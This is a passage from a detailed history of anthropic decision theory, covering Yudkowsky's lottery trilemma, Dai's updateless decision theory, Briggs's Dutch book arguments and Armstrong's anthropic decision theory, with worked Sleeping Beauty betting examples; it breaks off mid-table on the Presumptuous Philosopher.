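The last response starts from quantum mechanics, where the trick fails. When a quantum branch splits, its weight is divided among the new branches, and when branches merge, their weights add. Splitting into a trillion branches and then merging them would therefore leave the chance of winning at the original one in a billion. But Yudkowsky did not see how a similar rule could apply to computers, since anyone can add processors to a mind or take them away.

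Katja Grace later defended something close to Bostrom's answer with a smaller lottery. You have an even chance of winning, and if you win, you later become four people. Counting copies gives an 80% chance of being a winner at the later time, while the probability rule gives 50%. Grace argued that the two figures are answers to different questions. If exactly one later person is really you, you should expect a 50% chance of winning. Someone who wakes up at the later time, knowing only that they are one of the people who might be there, should be 80% sure that they have won.

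If you instead want to know how likely a typical successor is to be a winner, 80% is right, and Grace thought that this breaks no law of probability. The rule needs the chance that a later person has a win in their past, whereas Yudkowsky's version used the chance of seeing the win when it happened. The chance of having a win in one's past is also 80%, because four of the five later people share the winner's past. Bostrom's answer is therefore consistent, but a person worried about the future could be asking either question.

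UDT specifies what to do without any expectation of what one will see next, so Yudkowsky did not adopt it. Dai asked why the lack of expectations should matter for a friendly AI, as long as the AI knew what to do. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about what he would see next, so an AI acting for him would have to care about it too. He also doubted that people could choose what to expect by choosing which future selves to care about. Someone who resolved to care only about the versions of himself who see a quantum coin land heads would still see plenty of tails in a hundred tosses.

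Dai agreed that he could not yet translate such preferences into UDT, but he was less sure that they were worth keeping. Humans evolved in a world where nobody could copy a mind, and caring about what you will experience next might be no more fundamental than being afraid to step into a teleporter. For people who wanted to keep this preference, he suggested making a copy of themselves and switching the copy to UDT before running it. They could then give the copy most of their resources and live an ordinary, uncopied life under its protection.

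## 2009 to 2011: the decision theory workshop and Armstrong's path to UDT

After the exchanges of September 2009, some of the work on updateless decision theory moved from LessWrong to a workshop and a mailing list. Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011, described the move in a history of AI risk he posted in March 2012. Armstrong worked out his views in public, and in February 2011 he gave up SIA and adopted UDT.

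### The workshop and the mailing list

According to Muehlhauser, the 2009 discussions led first to the workshop and then to the list. He doesn't say when the workshop took place, who attended or what they discussed. A reader's comment from about 2010 mentions a list called "decision-theory-workshop", so the workshop had probably taken place by then. Whether anyone from Oxford took part is unknown.

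In a 2014 comment on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, a LessWrong member recalled that the list was a Google Group for discussing UDT and "ADT", and that it had gone quiet. "ADT" may refer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory or to ambient decision theory, an offshoot of UDT. The person announcing the new group had never heard of the old one. One subscriber recalled asking the old list whether decision theory had to be a very small part of building a general AI, and never hearing a strong argument that it did.

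Muehlhauser mentioned two results that members had later posted on LessWrong. One was a model of UDT that uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The other used formulas of arithmetic that behave like agents making decisions.

He originally wrote that the list hosted some of the "most advanced" work in decision theory in the world. A commenter asked him to stop saying this, calling it false in many senses, and he changed "advanced" to "interesting". The commenter also corrected his account of who had done what, saying that Yudkowsky's paper on TDT contained Yudkowsky's own results, which LessWrong had barely influenced, while the online discussions had produced the many variants of UDT.

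*How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor…* reports that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that nobody had done more to explain it to academic philosophers. If he was right about the lack of explanation, few specialists had seen enough of the work to judge it.

Dai contributed to this work but was not on the institute's staff, and another contributor to the list said in about 2010 that the institute did not fund him. Dai had found people to talk to on LessWrong. In *Stupid questions open thread round 4*, a commenter who is evidently Dai recalls that he had previously been able to explain his ideas on decision theory to one or two people at most, even though he ran a busy mailing list of his own.

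### Visiting fellows and contacts with Oxford

The institute also brought visiting fellows to California for a few months at a time, providing room, board and, if they needed it, airfare. In late 2009 Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* listed decision theory and anthropic inference among the current projects.

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and some of his colleagues. They told him that the fellows were modelling friendliness in AI and thinking about why we see no sign of alien civilisations. When Murray checked the notes, he added that the fellows had also been "formalizing and Revising Updateless Decision Theory". He gave no names or results. The programme ended that March, and a summer course in rationality replaced it.

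The institute's staff were in close contact with FHI, though not necessarily about anthropics. In early 2012 someone from the institute wrote that researchers at the two organisations and a few others had spent "thousands upon thousands of hours" talking about strategy for advanced AI. The writer expected much of the work to appear in Bostrom's next book. Carl Shulman, an institute employee, had just spent two weeks in Oxford, working with FHI almost every day. The clearest joint work on anthropics from these years is a paper by Shulman and Bostrom on observation selection effects and the difficulty of creating AI.

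Armstrong eventually belonged to both groups. When he spoke on anthropic decision theory at a Cambridge conference in 2015, MIRI, as the institute was by then called, listed him as one of its research associates, with Oxford in brackets. It did not say when he had become an associate, so he may not have held both positions when he wrote the February 2011 posts.

### Chocolate bars and a million-to-one ticket

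In 2009 Armstrong supported SIA. That year he wrote about agents whose decisions are correlated, and posted an argument for SIA based on creating and destroying people. In a two-person version, someone creates both people and flips a fair coin, then destroys one of them at random on heads and spares both on tails. Each person has a 1/2 chance of surviving on heads and is certain to survive on tails, so a survivor who updates in the ordinary way gives heads a probability of 1/3. If it makes no difference whether the missing person was destroyed or never created, the probability of heads is also 1/3 in the incubator, which is SIA's answer.

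In February 2011 Armstrong returned to Yudkowsky's lottery, in which a winner is briefly copied a trillion times. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* credits Dai with the point that UDT moves the difficulty of anthropics from probabilities to the utility function. It also credits a reader called ata, who argued that only the resulting decisions matter, since nobody can tell two theories apart if they always lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong applied this to expectations about one's own future by asking what trades he would make, with chocolate bars as money, rather than whether he would expect to win.

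Armstrong's ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. He began with his intuitions. He favoured SIA and felt that a hundred copies having the same pleasant experience were no better than one, so before the draw he cared about the average amount of chocolate his future copies would get. Once the copies existed, each would care about its own chocolate.

Suppose that everyone who wakes after the draw, before hearing the result, may give up one chocolate bar and receive two if the ticket won. Before the draw, Armstrong values accepting at 2/1,000,000 − 1, a loss of almost a whole bar. After the draw, SIA multiplies the weight of winning by a trillion, which makes the odds of having won a million to one, so he now expects to gain almost a whole bar by accepting. He would give up some chocolate to have the offer withdrawn before the draw and more to have it restored afterwards, which would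 leave him with the original offer and less chocolate.

One reader did not think this was a real change of preference. Suppose you know you are about to have a breakdown, during which you will wrongly believe you have less than an hour to live and so turn down a trade that gives five bars later for one now. It would be sensible to give someone two bars to make the trade for you. The reader thought Armstrong's copies had also lost knowledge, because they no longer knew whether they were the one who would survive. But the breakdown gives you a false belief, whereas Armstrong's copies believe exactly what follows from SIA.

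Another reader blamed the averaging, arguing that if only the average over your surviving copies matters, you should spend everything on lottery tickets and kill yourself wherever you lose. Armstrong replied that this depended on the value he gave to worlds with no copies of him, and that crazy answers were a smaller problem than being exploitable because they could be patched. The reader answered that people usually notice when someone is exploiting them and stop after losing a little money, while a crazy policy can do permanent damage. Armstrong accepted this for people but not for an AI, which would either lose again and again or patch itself in unpredictable ways. The reader thought it was too early to tell, and that patching under supervision might work better than seeking logically perfect ethics.

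On 16 February Armstrong replaced his intuitions with a few assumptions that allow only one way of spreading a utility function over copies. The next day, in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III*, he applied the result to the lottery. Bars that go to different copies now add up. Before the draw, he would give up one bar so that every copy would get two if he won, since that is worth 2 × 10^12 / 10^6 − 1, or almost two million bars. He would still refuse to give up a bar if the two would go to a single copy, or to the one person left after the merger. He favours accepting the later trade both before and after the draw, so the conflict over it disappears.

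Armstrong gave three interpretations of these choices. For the trade offered after the draw, they work out as follows.

| | Probability of having won | Value of each bar if you won | Bars your choice affects if you won | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, counting only your own bars | 0.999999 | 1 | yours | about 1 |
| SSA, counting only your own bars | 0.000001 | 1 trillion | yours | about 1 million |
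| Objective probability, counting all copies' bars | 0.000001 | 1 | all copies' | about 1 million |

The trillion appears in the probability in the first row, the value of chocolate in the second and the reach of the decision in the third. The totals differ only by a constant factor of about a million, the expected number of people who wake. This factor doesn't change which choice is best, and neither did dividing by the number of deciders in Bostrom's scheme of shared responsibility.

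The first interpretation has a drawback for anyone who wants stable expectations. Before the draw, Armstrong would not expect to win, but as soon as he woke he would feel almost sure that he had won. Under either of the other interpretations, he would never expect to have won. He thought that scaling the value of chocolate by the number of copies was ugly, and chose objective probabilities with total impact as the most elegant interpretation, which he noted was close to UDT.

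### Finding the theory inside UDT

On 18 February Armstrong published a post about falling out of love with SIA. Later that month he reported that he had set out three weeks earlier to find a new theory of anthropics that could handle copying, deletion, merging and correlated decisions, and had "come full circle", finding that UDT already contained the theory he wanted.

To evaluate an action, you suppose that everyone who faces the same decision as you, and will decide it the same way, takes that action. You then calculate the expected utility using the objective probability of every world, including worlds in which you do not exist:

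EU(a) = Σ P(world) × U(world, if everyone making this decision chooses a).

The formula doesn't depend on which person you are, so the utility function U has to represent any selfishness or concern for your copies. Armstrong thought people usually underestimated how much U would then have to account for.

In one of Armstrong's examples, two people are alive, and one of them, chosen at random, is asked to pay $Y to create a third. All three value the third person's existence at $1. If they care about one another's money as much as their own, creating the third person is worth 1 − Y, because everyone counts the whole cost. If each cares only about their own money, Armstrong puts the value at 1 − Y/3, because each has a one-in-three chance of paying. At a price of $2, the altruists would lose $1 and refuse, while the selfish people would expect to gain about 33 cents and agree.

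Dividing by three includes the new person among the people you might be, so Armstrong's selfish agent ignores even its knowledge that it already exists. If you use the knowledge that you are one of the original two, your chance of paying is 1/2, the value is 1 − Y/2, and you gain nothing at $2.

He also changed the charity version of Psy-Kosh's problem, in which one of ten people becomes a decider on heads and nine do on tails. If all ten care about the donation, they should plan to say "nay". Armstrong then supposed that only the deciders get any satisfaction from it. Before the roles are known, the two plans are worth

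- "yea": ½ × 1/10 × $100 + ½ × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455
- "nay": ½ × 1/10 × $700 + ½ × 9/10 × $700 = $350

so the deciders should say "yea". Dividing both figures by the one-half chance of being a decider gives $910 and $700, the same values that had seemed to lead the deciders astray in the original story. Those values are correct for people who have nothing at stake unless they are asked to decide.

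This also explains the flaw in his 2009 argument for SIA. People who have been destroyed cannot gain or lose from a bet, just as the non-deciders in the selfish story get nothing from the donation. The argument left out cases like Psy-Kosh's original problem, where people with no say still care about the result.

One reader objected to replacing probabilities with decisions. Suppose a woman lives on Monday, and a man will live on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. If she values him as much as herself, she should be willing to give up one cube of chocolate to guarantee him two if he exists. If she is selfish, she will give up nothing. The reader thought it very wrong to conclude that the probability she assigns to his existence has dropped from 1/2 to zero just because she stopped caring about him. Armstrong answered that he found probabilities useful only for the decisions they lead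 to.

The reader preferred Radford Neal's theory of full non-indexical conditioning, in which you update on the fact that somebody exists with exactly your memories and experiences, rather than on "I am here". Armstrong said he had once been a great believer in it too, but had found a flaw. The flaw appears when identical copies, who do not know how many of them there are, will each toss a coin twenty times. Before the tosses they are all alike, so the theory gives them no reason to think that there are many of them. Afterwards, each has seen one of about a million possible sequences, and somebody is almost a thousand times more likely to have seen that sequence if there are a thousand copies than if there is one. They therefore know in advance that the tosses will make them favour a larger population, whatever the results.

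The reader suggested a repair, then found a problem with it and gave up both the theory and the idea that every sensible version of Sleeping Beauty must have one correct answer. Armstrong wished he could say he had dropped SIA and Neal's theory as quickly, but it had been "a long process". He turned the approach into a theory of its own in *Anthropic decision theory* (October 2011).

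## 2011 to 2017: Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) starts from the observation that Beauty's probabilities on waking don't by themselves determine what she will do. Armstrong illustrates this by turning the bet on tails into a coupon that pays £1 on tails and that Beauty can buy at every waking. As before, she wants the largest total winnings. The most she will pay for the coupon depends on both her decision theory and her rule for probabilities. Under EDT, the gain on tails counts twice because she expects to buy at both wakings.

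| | Value of buying at price x | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x | £2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x | £4/5 |

Judged ex ante, from before the toss, a policy of buying at price x is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive below £2/3. Only the two middle rows match the plan that Beauty would make on Sunday. A causal decision theorist using SSA turns down a coupon at 60 pence, although buying at that price would earn her an average of 10 pence a run. An evidential decision theorist using SIA makes the opposite mistake at any price between £2/3 and £4/5. At 75 pence she expects to gain about 8 pence whenever she wakes and buys, yet the policy loses her an average of 12.5 pence a run.

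The agents in the two middle rows buy the same coupons for different reasons, so Beauty's bets alone do not reveal her probabilities. A LessWrong reader objected that you can normally work out someone's probabilities from their bets if you know what they want. Armstrong answered that in anthropic problems you also need to know what they think their decision affects. He added that it was a mistake to ask which of these agents has the real odds.

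Armstrong pursued this in *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough*, a 2012 FHI report, arguing that the debate overrated anthropic probabilities and neglected whether copies regard their decisions as linked. However, the two middle rows match only if everyone in SSA's reference class faces the decision. In Yudkowsky's green and red rooms, only the copies in green rooms decide, and an agent that uses SSA and counts the full result for the group accepts the bad bet.

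### Briggs's betting argument

The philosopher R. A. Briggs chose among the four combinations in another way, by checking which of them a bookmaker could exploit with a Dutch book, a combination of bets that each look acceptable on their own but together guarantee a loss. The argument appears in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009), and Armstrong cites the version published as a paper in 2010.

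A Dutch book is a fair test only if Beauty knows when the bookmaker will come. Joseph Halpern had proposed one against thirders, who give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes a second bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which leaves her $5 down either way. But if she knows the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she can tell when he arrives that it is Monday. She then gives heads a probability of 1/2 and refuses the second bet. If he also comes on Tuesday, she takes the second bet twice on tails and ends up $5 ahead.

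Christopher Hitchcock avoided this problem by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty and make the same offer at every waking. Hitchcock's bets work against some halfers, who give heads a probability of 1/2, and Briggs added a set that works against some thirders. In both sets, a few extra cents on every payout would make the bets worth accepting.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
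| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs's bet at each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows CDT sees Hitchcock's second bet as an even gamble and accepts it. A halfer who follows EDT expects to take the bet twice on tails, values it at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5, and refuses. An evidential thirder values Briggs's second bet at ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = $0 before the extra cents, which make it favorable, so she accepts it and is Dutch-booked. A causal thirder counts only one win of $5 on tails and refuses.

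Briggs then proved that no Dutch book can catch the other two combinations, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer. Both accept a bet exactly when

Σ (probability of the world × number of wakings in it × payoff at each waking)

is positive. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to bet the same way at wakings she cannot tell apart, and that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin. Briggs's halfer also differs from SSA in one respect. On learning that it is Monday, she keeps heads at 1/2, where SSA would raise it to 2/3, because she updates only on facts about what the world is like and not on facts about her place in it.

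Measuring accuracy gave Briggs the same pairing. A common penalty for a probability is the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If Beauty gives heads a probability of q, her expected penalty added up over all her wakings is

½(1 − q)² + ½ × 2q²,

which is smallest when q is 1/3. If she averages the penalty over the wakings in each world, the 2 disappears and the best q is 1/2. Briggs argued that causal decision theorists should use the total, since being accurate at one waking doesn't cause accuracy at another. Evidential decision theorists should use the average, because accuracy at one waking is decisive evidence of accuracy at the other and would otherwise count twice.

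Briggs had one argument for the thirders that did not depend on decision theory. It used a variation by Michael Titelbaum in which a friend leaves coloured paper in Beauty's room, red on one day and blue on the other, in an order decided by chance. Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. A halfer of Briggs's kind updates on the fact that Beauty sees red at some point, which has a probability of 1/2 on heads but is certain on tails. The halfer's probability for heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and it would have dropped just as far if the paper had been blue. A thirder stays at 1/3, so this irrelevant detail changes only the halfer's answer.

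Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, later showed that the evidential halfer was less safe than she had seemed. For a variant of the problem, he constructed bets that guarantee a loss for evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires Beauty to treat her choice as evidence about what she would do at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical, as well as at wakings where it is the same. Dai's two numbered copies also had different but symmetrical information, since one saw a 1 and the other a 2.

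Armstrong counted Briggs's work as a precedent for his own, because both safe combinations lead to the bets a thirder would make. But he thought the betting arguments took for granted how much Beauty's copies care about one another. Suppose the incubator creates two people who are indifferent to each other, and each loses $10 on tails. Together they lose $20, but each cares only about their own $10, so neither suffers the loss that Hitchcock's argument needs. Armstrong considered the failure of Dutch books to decide between SSA and SIA one of the strongest reasons to think ordinary probability is the wrong tool for these problems.

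### Three principles

Armstrong put a near-final version of his paper on the preprint server arXiv in October 2011. He explained it in six posts on LessWrong, beginning on 1 November with *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011). FHI published a revised version as a technical report in September 2017.

The theory uses only what everyone can agree on. This includes the non-anthropic probabilities, which are those an outsider would give (1/2 for each side of the coin), what Beauty wants, the fact that her copies are identical, and ordinary expected utility for choices that raise no anthropic questions. Armstrong added three principles, listed from the one he found most intuitive to the one he found least.

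The first principle, anthropic diachronic consistency, is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later copy will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. People do this by leaving money in escrow or making a public promise. An agent with access to its own decision procedure could rewrite it to commit itself. If an agent's preferences change predictably and it can't commit itself, someone can sell it a thing now and buy it back later for less. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself for both Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit herself for Tuesday because she will have forgotten by then.

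In the incubator case, nobody exists before the coin toss, so nobody can make the commitment. Armstrong dealt with this through a second principle, irrelevant outside details. Identical agents who face identical choices, with the same probabilities and the same consequences for their utilities, should decide the same way, however they got there. To support this, he imagined giving Beauty another drug that removes her memories from before Monday but leaves her knowledge and preferences alone. Someone then offers to restore the memories, for a fee, while she decides about the coupon. She should not pay, because nothing in them would help her decide. If her past makes no difference to her decision, a person who never had a past should choose as she does.

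Selfish copies need a third principle because they want different things. Armstrong compared them to two nationalists from different countries who describe their preferences in the same words, "my country right or wrong", but are on opposite sides. Diachronic consistency does not apply to selfish copies because it covers only agents whose preferences stay the same.

The third principle is called "irrelevant inside details". Under this principle, agents should make the same decisions in two situations if both have the same set-up, the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utility for each agent from each combination, and all the agents know this. Identical Beauties can only all buy or all refuse, unless they choose at random, in which case they would all use the same probability of buying.

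A causal decision theorist can object that this principle assumes evidential reasoning. If her choice has no effect on her copy's, she sees no reason why she should consider only the outcomes in which they choose alike. Armstrong acknowledged that the principle seems to assume this. He answered that any agent, even a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to follow the principle, so selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all. This explains why a causal decision theorist would welcome the deal, but it gives her no reason to keep it once she is alone with the coupon. She can reject the third principle and still accept Armstrong's results for agents who are not selfish, because those results don't depend on it.

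### What Beauty pays depends on what she wants

The simplest case is a Beauty with an impersonal goal, such as making paperclips or raising a company's share price, who spends all her winnings on it. Armstrong called such agents selfless in 2011 and non-indexical in 2017, because no "I" or "my" appears in their goals. On Sunday she knows that after tails she will get the offer twice and answer it the same way both times, with all the winnings going to the same cause. Buying at price x has an expected value of 1 − 3x/2 to the cause, so she commits to buying below £2/3. The principle of irrelevant outside details gives the same price for people in the incubator who have such a goal.

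A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of everyone's wellbeing, also pays up to £2/3, because she values the money for the good it does each winner, and on tails there are two winners. She need not care about the whole world, as long as she doesn't mind which Beauty gets a chocolate bar, and she may still prefer that Cinderella not get one. If she does care about everyone, she should also count the seller's losses, so Armstrong specified that an unconscious machine sells the coupon.

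An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people. If she counts only the Beauties, each waking as a separate person, buying is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,

and she pays up to 50 pence. Averaging seems more natural for separate people in the incubator than for one woman on two days. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Armstrong suggested a way to make sense of it for a single Beauty. She takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it immediately and values only the memory of the pleasure. Because of the drug, after the experiment she will remember eating it once, even if she ate it twice.

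The price changes if she also cares about other people. Suppose Ω others exist whatever the coin does. On tails, the two gains are spread over 2 + Ω people, and on heads the one loss is spread over 1 + Ω. She buys when

2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) − x/(1 + Ω)

is positive, which means at any price below 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). With nobody else in the world the limit is 50 pence. One other person raises it to about 57 pence, ten raise it to 65, and a very large population brings it close to £2/3, the total utilitarian's price.

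SSA has the same problem with its reference class. If the class contains those Ω people along with the Beauties, SSA also gives tails a probability of 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). Armstrong saw the old complaint that SSA's answers depend on the reference class as closely analogous to the complaint that an average utilitarian's choices depend on which strangers she counts. ADT keeps this dependence but makes it a question about values. Beauty may be able to say whom she cares about, whereas Bostrom never found a rule that determines the right reference class.

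Selfishness is harder to define than altruism, because even a selfish agent has to value some future version of itself to plan. Armstrong used two definitions. A physically selfish agent cares only about its own particular body. A psychologically selfish agent doesn't care about a second copy that exists alongside it, but if only one copy exists, it values that copy as itself.

Armstrong named the two possible people in the incubator Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and they are identical except for their names. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create either one, and on tails it creates both. The rows for the three worlds give the value of buying, from Sleeping Beauty's point of view.

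| | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | 1 − 3x/2 | ½ − x | ½ − 3x/4 | ½ − x |
| Buys below | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as the average utilitarian in every world, so by the principle of irrelevant inside details she pays the same price. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is half the total utilitarian's at any price. Armstrong applied the same principle here, since halving a utility function doesn't change which decisions maximize it. The principle applies less exactly in this case, because the halved utilities match the physically selfish agent's only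 after you average the two heads worlds. Halving the total utilitarian's figures gives −x/2 in each of those worlds, while the physically selfish agent has −x in one and 0 in the other.

The factor of two does change how much people with mixed motives will pay. Someone who adds the total and average utilitarians' utilities together values buying at 3/2 − 5x/2 and pays up to 60 pence. If she replaces the total utilitarian part with physical selfishness, the value is 1 − 7x/4 and she pays up to about 57 pence.

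The principle behind the selfish results had needed a repair in 2011, when Armstrong called it "isomorphic decisions". In the comments on the fourth post, a reader called Manfred offered a counterexample with a second coin toss. One person exists after heads and heads, nobody after heads and tails, and one person after each of the two results that begin with tails. The coupon still pays £1 if the first toss was tails. Three people might exist, as before, and they face the same payoffs. But no world now has two people in it, so an average utilitarian values buying at

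¼(−x) + ¼(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x) = ¼(2 − 3x)

and pays up to £2/3 instead of 50 pence. Armstrong answered that moving people into different worlds changes the very thing an average utilitarian cares about. He amended the principle to require the same worlds with the same number of people in each.

The 2011 version had only one kind of selfish agent, who paid up to 50 pence. Dai's objections to it started a long argument about what selfishness means.

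### Agents who are not identical

So far, the Beauties have been exact copies and have known it. To extend the theory to other agents, Armstrong defined a linking between two agents' decisions as a restriction on which combinations of decisions they can reach, such as "We will both decide the same way" or "we will decide in opposite ways".

Armstrong called a linking self-confirming if two agents who both believe it will make decisions that fit it. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, if both players believe they will decide the same way, both cooperate, so the belief is true. If both believe they will decide in opposite ways, each expects 0 from cooperating and 6 from refusing, so both refuse and the belief is false.

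An agent that follows ADT adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. In an earlier, simpler wording, the agent finds every decision linked to its own and chooses as if it controlled them all. For identical Beauties, ADT gives the same prices that Armstrong derived from the three principles.

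He explained the appeal of this with an imaginary brand, X, that forces its bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist who was offered the brand would decline it, because wearing it has no effect on what the others do. But if the agents had a common ancestor who cared about all of them, that ancestor would want every one of them to accept it, along with any other brand that worked the same way. Real agents have no such brands, but they may be able to get the same result by committing themselves in advance or by programming machines to decide for them.

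An ADT agent cooperates only if the other agent would do the same, which protects it from cooperating with someone who gives nothing in return. Causal decision theory can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which each agent expects the other to maximise utility as if their decisions were independent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe this will both defect, which confirms their belief but leaves them both worse off than another belief would.

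In Armstrong's coupon example, two agents share an impersonal goal but may differ in taste. Each independently has an equal chance of valuing a coupon at exactly what it pays or at 5 pence more, perhaps because of its colour. Whatever they think of the colour, both agents will buy below £2/3 and refuse above £2/3 plus 5 pence. The linking "we will make the same decision if the price is outside that range" is therefore always self-confirming, and at those prices the agents can act as identical Beauties would.

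Inside the range, the assumption that the agents' decisions are linked fails. Suppose a coupon costs 70 pence and both agents believe they will decide alike. An agent who likes the colour will buy and one who doesn't will refuse, so when there are two agents they will differ half the time. If they drop the belief, each considers only its own coupon. That coupon pays out on half of the tosses, so it is worth no more than about 55 pence even in a colour the agent likes. Both agents therefore refuse, and they decide alike only because they dropped the belief.

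Armstrong wanted to cover this range too, but he ran into a more general problem. Unlike identical agents, agents who differ can gain at one another's expense by following the same strategy, so they may disagree over which linking to adopt. Inside the 5-pence range, for example, an agent who likes the colour may prefer a different linking from one who does not, and it is unclear whether they should choose a linking before or after learning their tastes. There may be no linking that suits every agent at least as well as the alternatives. ADT is therefore incomplete without an agreed way of dividing the gains. Armstrong assumed that one existed, since the Sleeping Beauty problem does not require it.

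For this reason he claimed only that following the extended theory brings certain gains, not that every rational agent must follow it. Dai had run into the same difficulty in 2010, when he concluded that agents with different goals might need an explicit procedure for combining their preferences.

### A piece of UDT

The 2017 report describes ADT as "nothing but" the anthropic version of two more general theories, UDT and functional decision theory. In 2011, in the comments on his fourth post, Armstrong told Dai that he had not emphasised that ADT reduces to a simple form of UDT because he knew Dai did not want UDT published. Dai had asked him to cite the 2001 message that proposed a decision-theoretic approach to anthropic problems. The 2017 bibliography does not list the message, but a footnote directs readers to LessWrong's wiki page on UDT.

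ADT was easier to approach than UDT. Dai's algorithm relies on a mathematical intuition to work out which other decisions follow from its own, and nobody knew how to build one. Beauty doesn't need one in ADT, because she already knows that her copies are identical. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* (2017), his announcement of the FHI report, Armstrong wrote that ADT justifies the UDT approach to anthropics with fewer and more natural assumptions than UDT itself needs.

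Armstrong had hoped that philosophers interested in anthropics would read about ADT and go on to UDT. In a 2017 discussion under *The doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, he listed the seven journals that had rejected the paper: *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some had first asked for revisions, and the paper came close to acceptance a few times. Reviewers found it unimportant or did not want to give up anthropic probabilities, and those who disliked its explanations disagreed about what was wrong with them. Armstrong thought the paper did not fit any one specialism, and that the many philosophers who worked on anthropic probability saw a paper calling their question meaningless as "an interesting irrelevance".

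UDT had no full academic paper either. A contributor to the theory, commenting on Armstrong's announcement, recalled that in September 2011, the month before ADT appeared, the decision theory mailing list had discussed writing one. The contributor took much of the blame for the paper not being written but said Dai's reluctance to publish had also played a part.

The same commenter divided UDT's problems into four levels of difficulty. At the first level, an agent does not know which of several positions it occupies, and you can solve the problem as a one-player game with imperfect information. Armstrong's anthropic problems are at this level. At the second, the agent must first find its copies in the world, as in Newcomb's problem. The third adds limits on what the agent can compute, and the fourth adds other powerful agents with their own goals. The commenter considered the first two levels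 solved. By that measure, ADT covers the easiest part of UDT, but its unfinished rule for dividing gains belongs to the hardest.

Another reader asked why an idea already in UDT needed new names, especially since UDT1.1 had improved on the original by letting copies coordinate on different actions. Armstrong agreed that ADT held nothing of interest for decision theorists, but thought its results would still interest people working on anthropics.

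Manfred had a different complaint, that ADT reproduces UDT's answer to the charity version of Psy-Kosh's problem without explaining where the ordinary reasoning goes wrong. The problem was puzzling because updating on being a decider seems correct and yet gives the wrong answer. Armstrong suggested that the fault lies in how standard decision theory handles the decisions of identical agents who share a policy. This leaves open whether the 90% was reasonable to believe.

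In the 2017 discussion, a critic questioned the outside probabilities on which the method depends. These are obvious for a coin toss, but less so for whether the universe contains a Boltzmann brain that is a copy of you. Armstrong was willing to assign a probability to that. He rejected only the question of which copy you are, because you are both and control what both do. The critic replied that you form your outside view of the universe from your own observations, which would mean something quite different if you were a Boltzmann brain. Armstrong answered that the outside observer need not exist and that you could use any prior you liked, including one based on simplicity. He added that SSA and SIA need the same starting probabilities before they can adjust them, so anyone who uses either rule faces the same problem.

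## 2011 to 2018: extinction, big universes and the meaning of selfishness

Armstrong ended his 2011 series of posts with *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, which applied ADT to the Presumptuous Philosopher, Adam and Eve, and the Doomsday argument. The 2017 report keeps the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument and leaves Adam and Eve for a later paper. Bostrom had used the Presumptuous Philosopher against SIA, and the Doomsday argument bears on how likely humanity is to die out. Both were originally questions about what to believe, so Armstrong first had to turn them into choices.

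### The philosopher's bets

Armstrong puts a trillion observers (10^12) in the smaller universe, where Bostrom put a trillion trillion (10^24). Both put a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) in the larger one. SIA therefore favours the larger universe by 10^24 to one in Armstrong's version, instead of 10^12 to one, and the philosopher offers to bet at the higher odds.

Armstrong assumes that there is one presumptuous philosopher in the smaller universe and 10^24 in the larger, because the philosopher's reasoning requires more philosophers as well as more people. If each universe contained exactly one, he would be 10^24 times as likely to exist in the larger universe but 10^24 times less likely to be the philosopher there, so SIA would leave him at even odds. The philosophers all think alike, so they all make the same bet.

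Suppose the bet wins £1 if the universe is the larger one and loses £L if it is the smaller. ADT gives each universe its outside probability of one half.

| What the philosopher cares about | Value of the bet | Accepts if L is below |
|---|---|---|
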